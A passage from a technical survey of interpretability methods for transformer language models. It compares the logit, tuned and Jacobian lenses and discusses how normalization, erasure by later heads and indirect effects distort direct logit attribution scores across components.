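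The first rows of the table are also a reason for caution about the original evidence for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema's small model chose between singular and plural verbs, a task much like this one, and their rollout of attention weights had a correlation of 0.71 with blanking. In BERT, the corresponding correlation is −0.10, and fine-tuning raised it only to −0.07.

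## Does reading vectors as vocabulary words treat early and late components alike?

A vocabulary reading is meant to show the content that token maps leave out. It treats a vector from inside the model as if it were the final one. Early components are much further from the output than late ones, so the same reading may not suit both.

### The logit lens and its assumption

A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that the predictions it extracts from GPT-2's layers converge fairly steadily on the model's final answer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain it as a shortcut through the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ of a pre-norm model, $F_k(h_k)$ is what layer $k$ adds, and $W_U$ is the output matrix, the model's logits are

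$$\text{LN}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k \geq \ell} F_k(h_k)\Big)\, W_U$$

The logit lens replaces the sum with zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LN}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

This works only if layer $\ell$ already uses the same basis as the final layer, meaning that it stores each piece of information along the direction from which the output matrix reads it. Suppose the output matrix reads "dog" along (1, 0) and "cat" along (0, 1), but layer 5 stores "dog" along (0, 1) and a later layer moves it to (1, 0). The lens will print "cat" at layer 5, even though that layer correctly encodes "dog".

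Belrose and colleagues found that the lens fails on several model families. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top word was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favored some words over others. Its average word probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits.

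### Reading single components

The same procedure works on smaller parts of the model. A neuron in a feed-forward network adds its fixed row of $W_2$, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. Multiplying that row by $W_U$ shows which words the neuron promotes. Geva and colleagues used such readings in 2022 to interpret predictions, and *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) takes a similar approach. For an attention head, one can multiply its matrices by the embedding matrix $E$, which turns words into vectors, and the output matrix $W_U$. The resulting table, $E\, W_V W_O\, W_U$, shows which words the head would promote for each word it might attend to.

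This product starts with $E$, which assumes that the head receives unprocessed word vectors, and ends with $W_U$, which assumes that the head writes for the output. The first assumption is roughly true only near the bottom of the model and the second is more plausible near the top, so hardly any head in a deep model will meet both.

*Through the Looking Glass* tested how well a written vector keeps its direction in a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small. It added a small vector to the stream and compared the vector's direction with that of the resulting change at the end of the model. The cosine between the two was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2. For vectors added just before the last layer, it was between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of vector. Later layers reacted to the early additions, and those reactions made up most of the final change.

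In a pre-norm model, an early component's vector is still one of the terms in the final sum, so with the normalization frozen, its vocabulary reading gives exactly what that term adds to each word's logit. The reading doesn't show what later components did with the vector.

The sign of the activation also matters, and more so for some components than for others. An attention head suppresses the words on its list when the value it collects is negative. *Through the Looking Glass* amplified single channels of attention heads and checked whether the listed words became more likely. They did in 88 to 91 percent of trials when the list took the sign into account, but in only 47 to 49 percent when it did not, which is no better than chance. For feed-forward neurons, the figure was 93 to 94 percent. In models with gated feed-forward networks, nearly half of the components behind a prediction have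 negative activations, so a list made from weights alone would often present words the component suppresses as words it promotes.

### Early components write where the output matrix doesn't look

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026), who also wrote *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how far components' outputs lie from the directions that the output matrix reads. Oskin trained nine copies of a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, five of which reached normal quality. Oskin then passed the output of each attention and feed-forward block through the logit lens and measured the angle between the result and the model's final logits. An angle of 90 degrees means that the block contributes nothing directly to the prediction.

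In layers 1 to 7, the average angle between a component's reading and the final logits was 84.9 degrees for attention and 84.5 for feed-forward networks. Attention stayed near 82 degrees in the last layers, while the feed-forward angle fell to about 55 degrees at the output. At 85 degrees, 9 percent of a reading's length points along the final logits, compared with 57 percent at 55 degrees. Ranking components by how clearly their word lists match the prediction will therefore favor late feed-forward networks over all other components.

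In attention, the unreadable position serves a purpose. An attention head averages vectors from many tokens, so if those vectors contained predictions, the head would blur the predictions together. When Oskin rotated the value vectors by 10 degrees toward the output directions, the model's loss rose 64 times as much as it did after random rotations of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated vector, without mixing, the ratio was only 1.05. Blurring can't explain why feed-forward networks write in the same unreadable directions, because they don't mix tokens. Oskin suggests they do so because the content they work with is already in those directions, which is plausible but untested.

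The basis also changes from layer to layer. Although the residual connection copies each layer's input, the vector that the layer adds can rotate the result. If the stream holds (1, 0) and a layer adds (−0.13, 0.48), the result is (0.87, 0.48), which is nearly the same length but points 29 degrees away. Oskin found that the directions representing concepts turn by about 29 degrees per layer, and that a single rotation, fitted to ordinary text, describes most of the movement ($R^2$ of 0.93, against 0.76 assuming no movement). In two copies of the model with different random starting points, the concept directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as for unrelated directions.

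These rotations stay within the directions that the output matrix ignores, so they don't produce the prediction. The last few layers add it as new content. Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fitting rotation explains only 38 percent of the change. Under the logit lens, the final prediction becomes and remains the top word from layer 9.2 on average, and at 39 percent of positions it does so only at the last layer. In this model, an early layer that doesn't show the answer may not yet contain it. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* builds on a different observation, that the last layers often barely change the residual stream and that early layers determine the prediction.

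Training can make every layer readable, but this does not make the components easier to compare. Oskin added a penalty that pushed each layer's reading toward the final prediction, and six of the resulting models performed almost as well as the originals. On average, the feed-forward networks in these six models together added 9,103 to the answer's logit, while attention subtracted 8,113. In the original models, the feed-forward total was 255.

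### A translator for each layer

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens tries to correct the basis. It gives every layer a translator, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and then applies the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix corrects for the change of basis. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts each translator so that the lens's word probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. It runs for 250 steps, using about 66 million tokens of text. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its predictions were better in all the model families tested. A translator trained for one layer usually worked well on neighboring layers too, which is consistent with a basis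 that changes gradually.

The choice of lens can reverse a result. For each example, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer at which Pythia 12B's answer settled and the point in training at which the model learned the example. One would expect harder examples to come late on both measures. On a task about recognizing paraphrased questions, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks, so the logit lens isn't always worse.

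A trained translator might find things in a vector that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues argue that their translator, the tuned lens, learns only from the model's own predictions, not from the correct answers, so its training doesn't reward it for learning more than the model has. They also tested this by finding the directions that most affect the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and erasing them from the model. Directions with a large effect on the lens also had a large effect on the model (a rank correlation of 0.89). They found no directions that mattered only to the lens.

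This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses, but not that the layer already contains the answer the lens prints. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the country where Lake Como lies, and a middle layer has computed "Italy" but not yet "Rome". A translator trained to match the final answer can learn to turn "Italy" into "Rome". Erasing "Italy" would then damage both the lens and the model, so the test would not reveal the problem. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps.

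Readings of the earliest layers have a similar problem. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After the first layer of Pythia, more than 75 percent of the top words were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine. But the guesses may come from the lens's translator, because if it could learn nothing from a vector, it would do best by always giving the average of the model's predictions, with a very common word at the top. Gupta and colleagues checked the lens further and maintain that the readings reflect what early layers contain.

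Their evidence for the middle layers is stronger because it includes a test without the lens. They took the stream vector from a prompt about the sentiment of a review and inserted it at the same layer while Pythia processed a multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top.

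Gurnee and colleagues' alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces the later layers with a matrix $J_\ell$ that describes how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ would change the final vector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $J_\ell$ is an average over many prompts and token positions. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing. The tuned lens predicts the output from the vector, while the Jacobian lens estimates what the vector does to the output, and these can differ a lot. For single layers of Oskin's model, the best linear prediction of what a layer adds and its average response to small changes had a cosine of only 0.44.

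The Jacobian lens does not make all layers equally readable either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses it only between 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth, the range that Gurnee and colleagues identified. *U-Space* (2026), a study of where uncertainty arises in language models, compared the lens with a variant designed to read early layers more cleanly, and found that the variant did no better in those layers on the study's task.

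Translators also make it harder to add up the contributions of different components. Suppose a component in layer 3 adds 1 along some direction, and a component in layer 20 always responds by adding 2 more, for a final total of 3. A translator for layer 3 learns to multiply by 3, because that predicts the final value, so the first component's score becomes 3. The second component's score is still 2, so the two scores add up to 5, because both include the second component's contribution.

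### What a component writes and what it reads

Neurons read from the stream as well as write to it. A neuron's activation depends on the dot product of its input weights (a column of $W_1$) with the normalized stream at its own layer. These weights are in that layer's basis, and the output matrix plays no part in the calculation. Translating them into vocabulary words with the output matrix therefore wrongly treats them as if they were in the final layer's basis.

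*Through the Looking Glass* avoids this with a table that gives each word an average vector at each layer. Oskin puts the word at a fixed position in several texts, records the vector entering each layer's feed-forward network at that position, and averages the vectors across the texts. The method requires no training. Oskin considers this an advantage over the tuned lens, because a trained translator is a second model that itself needs explaining. A neuron's input weights can be compared directly with the table's rows.

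To test the two readings, Oskin substituted 512 common tokens into other texts and recorded which eight activated each neuron most. Oskin then tried to identify those eight tokens from the neuron's weights alone.

| How the input weights are read | Strongest inputs identified |
|---|---|
| Through the output vocabulary | 7% |
| Through the layer's own token table | 58.9% |
| By chance | 1.6% |

The neurons, weights and words are the same in the first two rows, so the difference comes entirely from the basis.

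The basis also determines whether connections between components are visible. Oskin scored what middle-layer components pass to the later components that read them. When the writer was scored through the output matrix and the reader in its own layer's basis, the correlation was −0.02. When both were scored in the reader's basis, it was +0.28, and the links beat a random control of the same size in 76 percent of cases. A correlation of 0.28 is modest, but a researcher relying on the first result would have discarded real connections.

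Even in the right basis, attention and feed-forward components are not equally readable. The next table gives the chance-corrected overlap between predicted and actual inputs, with 256 candidate tokens.

| Component | Top 8 inputs | Top 64 inputs | Top 128 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention channel | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Feed-forward neuron | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| Feed-forward neuron, model with sigmoid activation | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

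The value an attention channel collects is a linear function of its input, which preserves the ranking of the words. The activation function in the ordinary model, GELU, falls slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs and then rises again, which changes the ranking further down the list. The sigmoid function always rises, and neurons that use it stay readable much further down. A lower score for a feed-forward neuron may therefore reflect the shape of its activation function rather than how specific the neuron is.

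Reading vectors as vocabulary words is also limited because only about 28 percent of an ordinary neuron's response falls on tokens that the model's embedding groups together as related. The other tokens look unrelated, but when sorted by which earlier layers drive the neuron to respond to them, they tend to form grammatical classes, such as modal verbs or words that open a sentence.

Readability is also a poor sign of a good language model. On an earlier version of the test with eight inputs, the five successful training runs scored between 34 and 38 percent. The three that produced poor language models scored higher, between 41 and 49 percent, because a model that represents less variety is easier to read.

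Oskin named components by the words they helped predict in 1.5 million predictions. This gave enough evidence to describe only 1 or 2 percent of the feed-forward neurons in the first layers, but a quarter of them at layer 6, half at layer 8 and 95 percent at the last layer. When a neuron had enough evidence, its words were about as coherent in early layers as in late ones. Early neurons are therefore hard to name because they rarely contribute much to the output directly, but they may still have consistent roles.

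### Readings of current open models

Researchers who use the logit lens on recent models often restrict it to late layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. It treats these readings as showing what can be decoded from a vector, not what caused the output. *PatchLens* (2026) similarly warns that a later layer may overwrite the top word, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the ranked word list.

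Comparisons between model families are riskier. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) gave three models pairs of math problems that differed only in names or number formats, and used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the top words differed. For pairs where the rewording led to a wrong answer, that layer averaged 9.1 in Mistral-7B, 13.0 in Llama-3-8B and 17.2 in Qwen2.5-7B. In all three models, these pairs diverged earlier than pairs where the answer stayed correct. This comparison within each model is fairly safe because it uses the same lens on the same model.

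Han and colleagues also link Mistral's early divergence to its number of wrong answers, the highest of the three models. This link depends on the lens working equally well at layer 9 in Mistral and Qwen, which they did not test. Their formula also omits the final normalization, whose learned weights can change which word ranks first.

Replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens does not always matter. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can be used to explain closed ones, the swap had no significant impact on the results for 100 yes-or-no questions, though the check used a single random seed and only some of the layers. In *LatentLens* (2026), which studies how language models represent images, the tuned lens made fewer image vectors interpretable than the logit lens for three of the four model pairs, and at most 1.8 percentage points more for the other. The paper's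 own method, also called LatentLens, made far more of them interpretable for every model. Someone using only the logit and tuned lenses might have concluded that these vectors contained little that words could describe.

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) checked whether the bias toward late layers distorts their ranking of attention heads. They looked for heads that find an answer in a long text when the question shares no words with it, and scored each head by how far its output points toward the answer word. In the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B, the highest-scoring heads were mostly in late layers, which could reflect where the method reads most accurately. But the top heads were still concentrated in late layers when they used a tuned lens on Gemma-3-27B. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B when they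 measured importance by replacing activations inside the model.

The late layers therefore seem to matter for this task. Which individual heads matter is less clear, since the top ten by word score and the top ten by replacement shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

### Silent, or read in the wrong basis?

An empty or meaningless word list shows only that a component adds little to the output directly. About a quarter of the components in Oskin's model contribute to predictions but are never among the strongest contributors to any prediction. But when Oskin ranked the inputs to the strongest components, about a third of the top inputs came from this group. These components influence the output through other components, so the output matrix is the wrong basis for reading what they write.

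This explanation needs evidence too, because almost any vector will produce some words if one tries enough lenses. It is convincing when the new basis comes from the layer that receives the vector and the resulting words predict the model's behavior on new texts. The readings should also do better than those from randomly chosen components. Oskin's token table passes such tests for a neuron's first few inputs but fails them further down the list. It is also worth checking that a trained translator would not give the same words for an uninformative vector.

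Some components have an effect that no word list can show in any basis. Oskin cites work by Stolfo and colleagues on "entropy neurons", which write almost entirely into directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. They change the length of the stream vector, so the final normalization divides everything else by a different number and the model becomes more or less confident. Removing these neurons would change the probability of every word, even though their word lists are correctly close to empty.

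Testing whether a component is silent therefore requires removing it. If removal changes neither the model's prediction nor its confidence, at the component's own position or at later ones, the component is silent on the texts tested. If removal has an effect but the word list is empty, the next step is to read the component's output in the basis of the layers that use it, and to check whether the component changes the length of the residual stream vector.

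## Do direct contributions to the output mean the same for every component?

A component's vocabulary reading gives one number for each word. This number is the component's direct logit attribution, the amount its output directly adds to that word's logit. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the technique as an extension of the logit lens from the whole residual stream to individual components. Direct logit attribution is the most natural candidate for a scale that attention heads, feed-forward networks and single neurons could share.

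### One unit for all components

In a pre-norm model, the final vector $r$ at a position is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that the components wrote there, $r = \sum_k c_k$. The model normalizes this vector and multiplies it by the output matrix. If $u_w$ is the column of that matrix for word $w$, the distributive law of layer normalization gives

$$\text{logit}_w = \sum_k \left( \frac{c_k - m(c_k)}{s(r)} \odot \gamma \right) \cdot u_w + \beta \cdot u_w$$

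Each term of the sum is the direct logit attribution of one component. The divisor $s(r)$ is the value from the actual run, so the terms add up exactly to the logit, apart from the constant $\beta \cdot u_w$. In a peri-norm model such as Gemma 3, scoring a single head also requires freezing the divisor of the normalization at the block's output.

These scores appear to meet all four conditions for a fair comparison. They all measure a contribution to the same logit, in the same unit. A component that writes nothing gets zero, and the scores add up to the logit. An attention head's score can also be split into one part for each token the head attends to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to measure how much each of two parts of a prompt contributes to the next word.

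Only differences between logits affect the predicted probabilities, so a component that adds 2 to every word's logit has a raw score of 2 for each word but no effect on the prediction. The difference between two words' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities, which is the reason *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives for attributing logit differences. *Through the Looking Glass* instead subtracts the average of all the words' output vectors from $u_w$, for a similar purpose.

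Researchers use the scores to rank different kinds of components. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied 50 small transformers trained on a problem in number theory. The second layer's feed-forward network had an average score 3.2 times that of the first layer's and 7.5 times that of a single attention head. The researchers then focused on the neurons in the second layer's network. Whether the feed-forward network and the attention head can be fairly compared this way depends on what the scores leave out.

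### When a component changes the divisor

Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), normalization only divides it by its length, and the word's direction in the output matrix is (1, 0). The vector's length is 5, so the word's logit is 3/5, or 0.6. One component wrote (3, 0) and another wrote (0, 4). The first gets a score of 0.6, and the second gets 0 because it wrote nothing in the word's direction.

If we remove the second component's output, the final vector becomes (3, 0), its length falls to 3, and the logit rises to 1.0. Although its score is zero, this component lowered the logit by 0.4, solely by making the vector longer.

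The 0.4 is the size of the component's direct effect, which one finds by subtracting its output from the final vector and normalizing again. Earlier and later components stay as they were. For a normalization that only divides by length, the error of the frozen score is

$$\text{direct effect} - \text{score} = \text{logit after removal} \times \left( \frac{\text{length after removal}}{\text{length before}} - 1 \right)$$

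In the example this is 1.0 × (3/5 − 1) = −0.4. Direct effects are more realistic than frozen scores, but they no longer sum to the logit. Here they are 0.6 and −0.4, which total 0.2, while the logit is 0.6.

For a component that is small compared with the final vector, the error is roughly minus the logit times the component's share of the final vector, measured by projection as Mickus and colleagues did. This error can be large relative to the component's score even when the vector's length hardly changes. For example, if a head supplies 1 percent of the final vector, the word's logit is 10, and the head's score is 0.3, the error is about −0.1. The true direct effect is then about 0.2, so the score is 50 percent too high.

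The error from freezing the divisor also varies between components. It is small for a component that writes at right angles to the final residual stream vector and large for one that writes a long vector along it. For a word with a positive logit, freezing the divisor therefore favors components that write in the direction the stream already points.

### GPT-2 with and without normalization

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error in GPT-2 Small by comparing the frozen score and the direct effect of every attention head, for the correct next word, on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. The average absolute difference was 49 percent of the average absolute direct effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent.

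Baroni and colleagues repeated the measurement on a version of the model without normalization. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, had shown how to make one by replacing the divisor of one normalization layer with a constant, training the model a little so that it can adapt, and then moving on to the next layer. Baroni and colleagues added a penalty that keeps vector lengths similar across tokens, and extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2. Their version of GPT-2 Small predicts text slightly worse than the original, with a loss of 2.88 instead of 2.79 on one of the test collections.

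| Version of GPT-2 Small | Average error of the frozen score |
|---|---|
| Original | 49% |
| Same extra training, normalization kept | 58% |
| Normalization removed | 0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, because without a varying divisor the last step is linear and subtracting a component changes the logit by exactly its score. The middle row is more informative because it rules out the extra training as the reason for the improvement.

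The 49 percent figure is limited evidence about other comparisons because the experiment covered only attention heads and measured error in raw logits. A whole feed-forward network often writes a longer vector than one head does, so its error could well be larger, but the experiment didn't measure it. The error in a raw logit grows with the logit, so it depends on where the zero of the logits lies. If two words have logits of 10 and 8, the head in the earlier example has an error of about 0.1 for the first word but only 0.02 for the difference between them. Scores for logit differences may therefore be more accurate than the raw-logit scores behind the 49 percent figure.

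Some neurons act mostly through the divisor, such as the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues described. Baroni and colleagues call them "confidence neurons". These neurons change all the logits by about the same amount, so their scores for any difference between words are close to zero, as was the score of the component that wrote (0, 4).

Baroni and colleagues fixed three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations, one at a time. In the original model, this made the predictions worse for all three. In the version without normalization, it had no effect, because the neurons had no normalization to act on. That version is also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely they spread over the possible words, averages 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. The researchers think that losing the confidence neurons' effect explains only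 part of this.

### Later heads that erase what an early head wrote

Interpreting even an exact direct effect assumes that what the component wrote is still in the residual stream at the end. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a model has far more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions, and speculated that some components free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of such deletion in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional stream.

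To follow a head's output through the model, they projected the stream vector onto it at each stage, using the same formula as Mickus and colleagues. A value of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it remains along its own direction. They did this on 300 passages for every component. The most striking result was for head 2 of the first layer, where the value stayed at about 1 until the end of the second layer and then fell to 0.12 after the attention block of the third. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction to the output, and together they typically removed 91 percent of it.

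Two components can write in opposite directions by coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to the early head. They subtracted the early head's output from the vectors that the six heads use to compute their values, and left the rest of the stream unchanged. After this subtraction, 0.91 of the early head's output remained after the block, instead of 0.12, so the six heads had been reading that output and writing its negative.

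This produces pairs of large scores that mostly cancel. Suppose the early head adds 2 to a logit and the later heads respond by subtracting 1.8. Their scores are 2 and −1.8, which are correct as terms of the sum, but the early head's output has raised the logit by only 0.2 in the end. Someone reading the list would conclude that the early head strongly supports the word and that the later heads oppose it, when the later heads are only removing most of what the early head added.

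In GELU-4L, Janiak and colleagues compared the early head's score with the part of the six erasing heads' score that came from reading the early head's output. They scored the heads on the difference between the model's top two words at every position in 30 passages. The correlation was −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of the early head's apparent contribution.

They then looked for prompts on which the score would mislead a researcher. The early head's output happens to lie along the output directions of a few tokens, including "bottom", "State" and "Church". So they wrote four prompts for which the model correctly predicts one of these tokens. For example, after "I went to university at Michigan", the logit for "State" is 1.89 higher than the logit for "University". The early head got a substantial score on all four.

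To test whether the head used the prompt, they replaced its input with unrelated text, 300 times for each prompt. Its score hardly changed, so the head favors "State" over "University" whatever the text is about. The scores of four other high-scoring heads changed a great deal in the same test, as expected of heads that respond to the prompt.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that the early head does not directly contribute to these predictions. That slightly overstates the result, because a push toward a word is a direct contribution even if it is constant, and the replacement test alone does not show that later heads cancel it. Their two results, that the push does not depend on the prompt and that most of what the head writes is gone by the end, are convincing together. They acknowledge that they studied a single head in a small model. They recommend averaging scores over prompts with different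 correct answers, which cancels a constant push, and checking the result by replacing activations.

Larger models show signs of the same problem. Gema and colleagues found that several heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B had high scores for retrieving an answer from a long text, but replacing their activations did not show them to be important. They suggest that either later components change or cancel what these heads write, or parallel routes make each head dispensable. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

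Erasure affects components unequally because only later components can erase an output. Any component in the layers above could erase the output of a first-layer head, but no component comes after the last feed-forward network. Removing normalization wouldn't solve this, because the original output and its erasure would still be separate terms in the sum.

### Influence through later components

An early component's score is too large when later components erase its output. Perhaps more often, the score is too small because it leaves out the effects its output has through other components.

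Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, separated each component's direct influence on the output of GPT-2 Small from its influence through later components. They gave the model unfinished sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured how much more probability it put on valid end years (33 and above) than on the others. To test a component, they replaced its output with what it produces when the start year ends in 01, which makes nearly any end year valid. They sent the replacement only along chosen connections, so they could change what the output matrix received from a component without changing what later components received, or the reverse. The table shows how far performance fell for three feed-forward networks, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

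| Feed-forward network | Direct connection to the output replaced | Connections through later feed-forward networks replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 14% | 39% |
| Layer 9 | 28% | 32% |
| Layer 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 10 is four times as important as layer 8 when measured by direct effect, but layer 8 is more important when measured by indirect effect. The last network, in layer 11, can affect the output only directly, so its direct score measures its whole effect. Layer 8's direct score leaves out most of its effect.

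The attention heads in this circuit show the problem more clearly. They copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where the feed-forward networks use it. Their outputs, read as vocabulary, mostly promote the start year itself, which is not a valid answer. For the sentence above, a head that helps the model avoid years up to 32 gets its highest score for "32". The score correctly describes what the head adds to the logits, but the head matters because it gives the later networks the cutoff for valid years.

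Components get no direct credit for what they write at other positions, because the logits at the end of the sentence depend directly only on the final vector there. Hanna and colleagues found that the heads rely on the feed-forward networks of the first four layers, which process the start year at its own position. Nothing these networks write at that position is added directly to the final vector at the end of the sentence, so their scores for the answer are zero by construction. The difference between their scores and that of the network in layer 10 would reflect their position more than their function.

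Current models give similar results. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, looked for the components that write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of an otherwise correct calculation. They scored each component by how many logits it directly added to the wrong sign's lead over the right one. In Gemma-3-27B, the late attention heads scored almost exactly zero. Yet on integration problems, removing one of them lowered the lead by 1.01 and removing another raised it by 1.36. On a second set of problems, the changes were in the same directions but at most about half as large. Agarwal and colleagues explain that these heads act through later feed-forward networks.

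In Phi-4 they found the opposite. One head had an average score of 2.89 on matrix problems, the highest of any component, while the best feed-forward network scored 1.72. Removing the head lowered the lead by only 0.46, and the effect vanished when they repeated the test. So one can't read 2.89 as the amount the model would lose without the head. The score may still be right, because later components can compensate for a missing head.

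### Why the rankings may still hold

Two studies support direct scores, at least against the objection about normalization. Hanna and colleagues worried that freezing the divisor might have distorted their readings, so they checked ten important neurons in the feed-forward network of layer 10. For each neuron, they replaced only its direct contribution to the output, let the model normalize the new final vector, and recorded how the logits of all the possible end years changed. The patterns essentially matched those from the logit lens, except in magnitude. The same held for the sum of the ten neurons' contributions, which suggests that the magnitudes differed by roughly the same factor for each neuron. If one neuron's scores had been ten times too large and another's correct, the pattern of the sum would have changed.

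Hanna and colleagues replaced a neuron's output with its output for a nearly identical sentence, which is a milder intervention than deleting each attention head's output, as Baroni and colleagues did. A replacement of similar size hardly changes the length of the final vector, so the divisor hardly changes either. The ten neurons also belong to one layer and write directly to the answer. The test therefore supports comparisons between these neurons and between years, but it provides little evidence about comparing a neuron with an attention head.

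Gema and colleagues make the argument in general terms. Their scores for attention heads leave out the final normalization, and they list three sources of error, from the mildest to the most severe for early heads:

| Source of error | Effect on the score | Can a linear correction such as the tuned lens fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The final normalization rescales the vector | changes magnitudes but not the ranking within one position | yes |
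| Later attention heads amplify or cancel the output | too low, or even the wrong sign | yes, in principle |
| Later feed-forward networks turn the output into something else | the contribution is invisible | no |

The first row provides the defense, because all the heads at one position share the same divisor and dividing by it can't change their order. Leaving out the learned weights $\gamma$ can change the order, unless one has already multiplied them into the output matrix.

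A 49 percent error does not contradict this argument, partly because an average error doesn't measure whether the scores rank the heads correctly. If three heads have direct effects of 4, 2 and 1 and scores of 6, 3 and 1.5, the average error is 50 percent and the ranking is correct. The average error is also 50 percent if two heads have direct effects of 2 and 1 and scores of 1 and 1.5, but the ranking is reversed. Baroni and colleagues report that the size of the error was not consistently proportional to the size of the effect, so GPT-2 Small probably doesn't match the first example exactly. A rank correlation between scores and direct effects at each position would measure how well the scores preserve the order.

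Second, the two results concern different operations. Gema and colleagues consider dividing a fixed set of scores by the actual divisor. Baroni and colleagues removed a head and recalculated the divisor, which is different for every head. In the earlier example, suppose three components write (3.2, 0), (0, 4) and (−0.2, 0), so the final vector is again (3, 4).

| Component wrote | Before division | Score with frozen divisor | Direct effect |
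|---|---|---|---|
| (3.2, 0) | 3.2 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

Dividing by 5 doesn't change the order, as Gema and colleagues argue. But the second component ranks above the third by score and far below it by direct effect. The top component stays on top because its score is large compared with the error. In a real model, the heads that write most strongly toward the answer will often keep their ranks for the same reason, but the order of the many heads with scores near zero is much less certain.

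The argument also applies only within a single position. Gema and colleagues average their scores over many answers without applying the divisor, so positions with a long final vector have more weight in the average. This may not matter much in practice. Heimersheim notes that in GPT-2 the divisor varies little between texts, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens, where it is much larger. An average that includes such tokens would be less reliable.

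Heimersheim offers a broader defense. If GPT-2 works almost as well without normalization, treating the divisor as a constant probably hides nothing important. But the model works that way only after further training. When Heimersheim replaced all the divisors with constants at once, the model broke and did not recover. A constant divisor also hides some things, such as the confidence neurons. Baroni and colleagues themselves recommend caution in using the altered models as stand-ins for the originals, since the two are similar inside but not identical.

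Even a perfect correction for normalization would leave the problems in the other two rows of the table. When Gema and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Gemma-3-27B, two heads in layer 11 of 62 appeared among the high scorers for the first time, which suggests that they act through later components. No linear correction can reveal a head whose output becomes useful only after a feed-forward network has transformed it, because such a head is indistinguishable from one that does nothing.

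## How much do the scores depend on the unit counted and the total used?

Suppose an attention head has three channels, which add +4, −3 and +2 to a word's logit. (A channel is one entry of the vector that a head collects, together with the row of $W_O$ that the entry multiplies. GPT-2's heads have 64 channels each.) If we count the head as one unit, it contributes 3. If we count each channel separately, the absolute values of the contributions total 9. A feed-forward neuron that adds 3 to the same logit is therefore as important as the head by the first count and a third as important by the second. Both comparisons use the same direct logit attributions, which are exact terms of the logit.

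### Channels or heads

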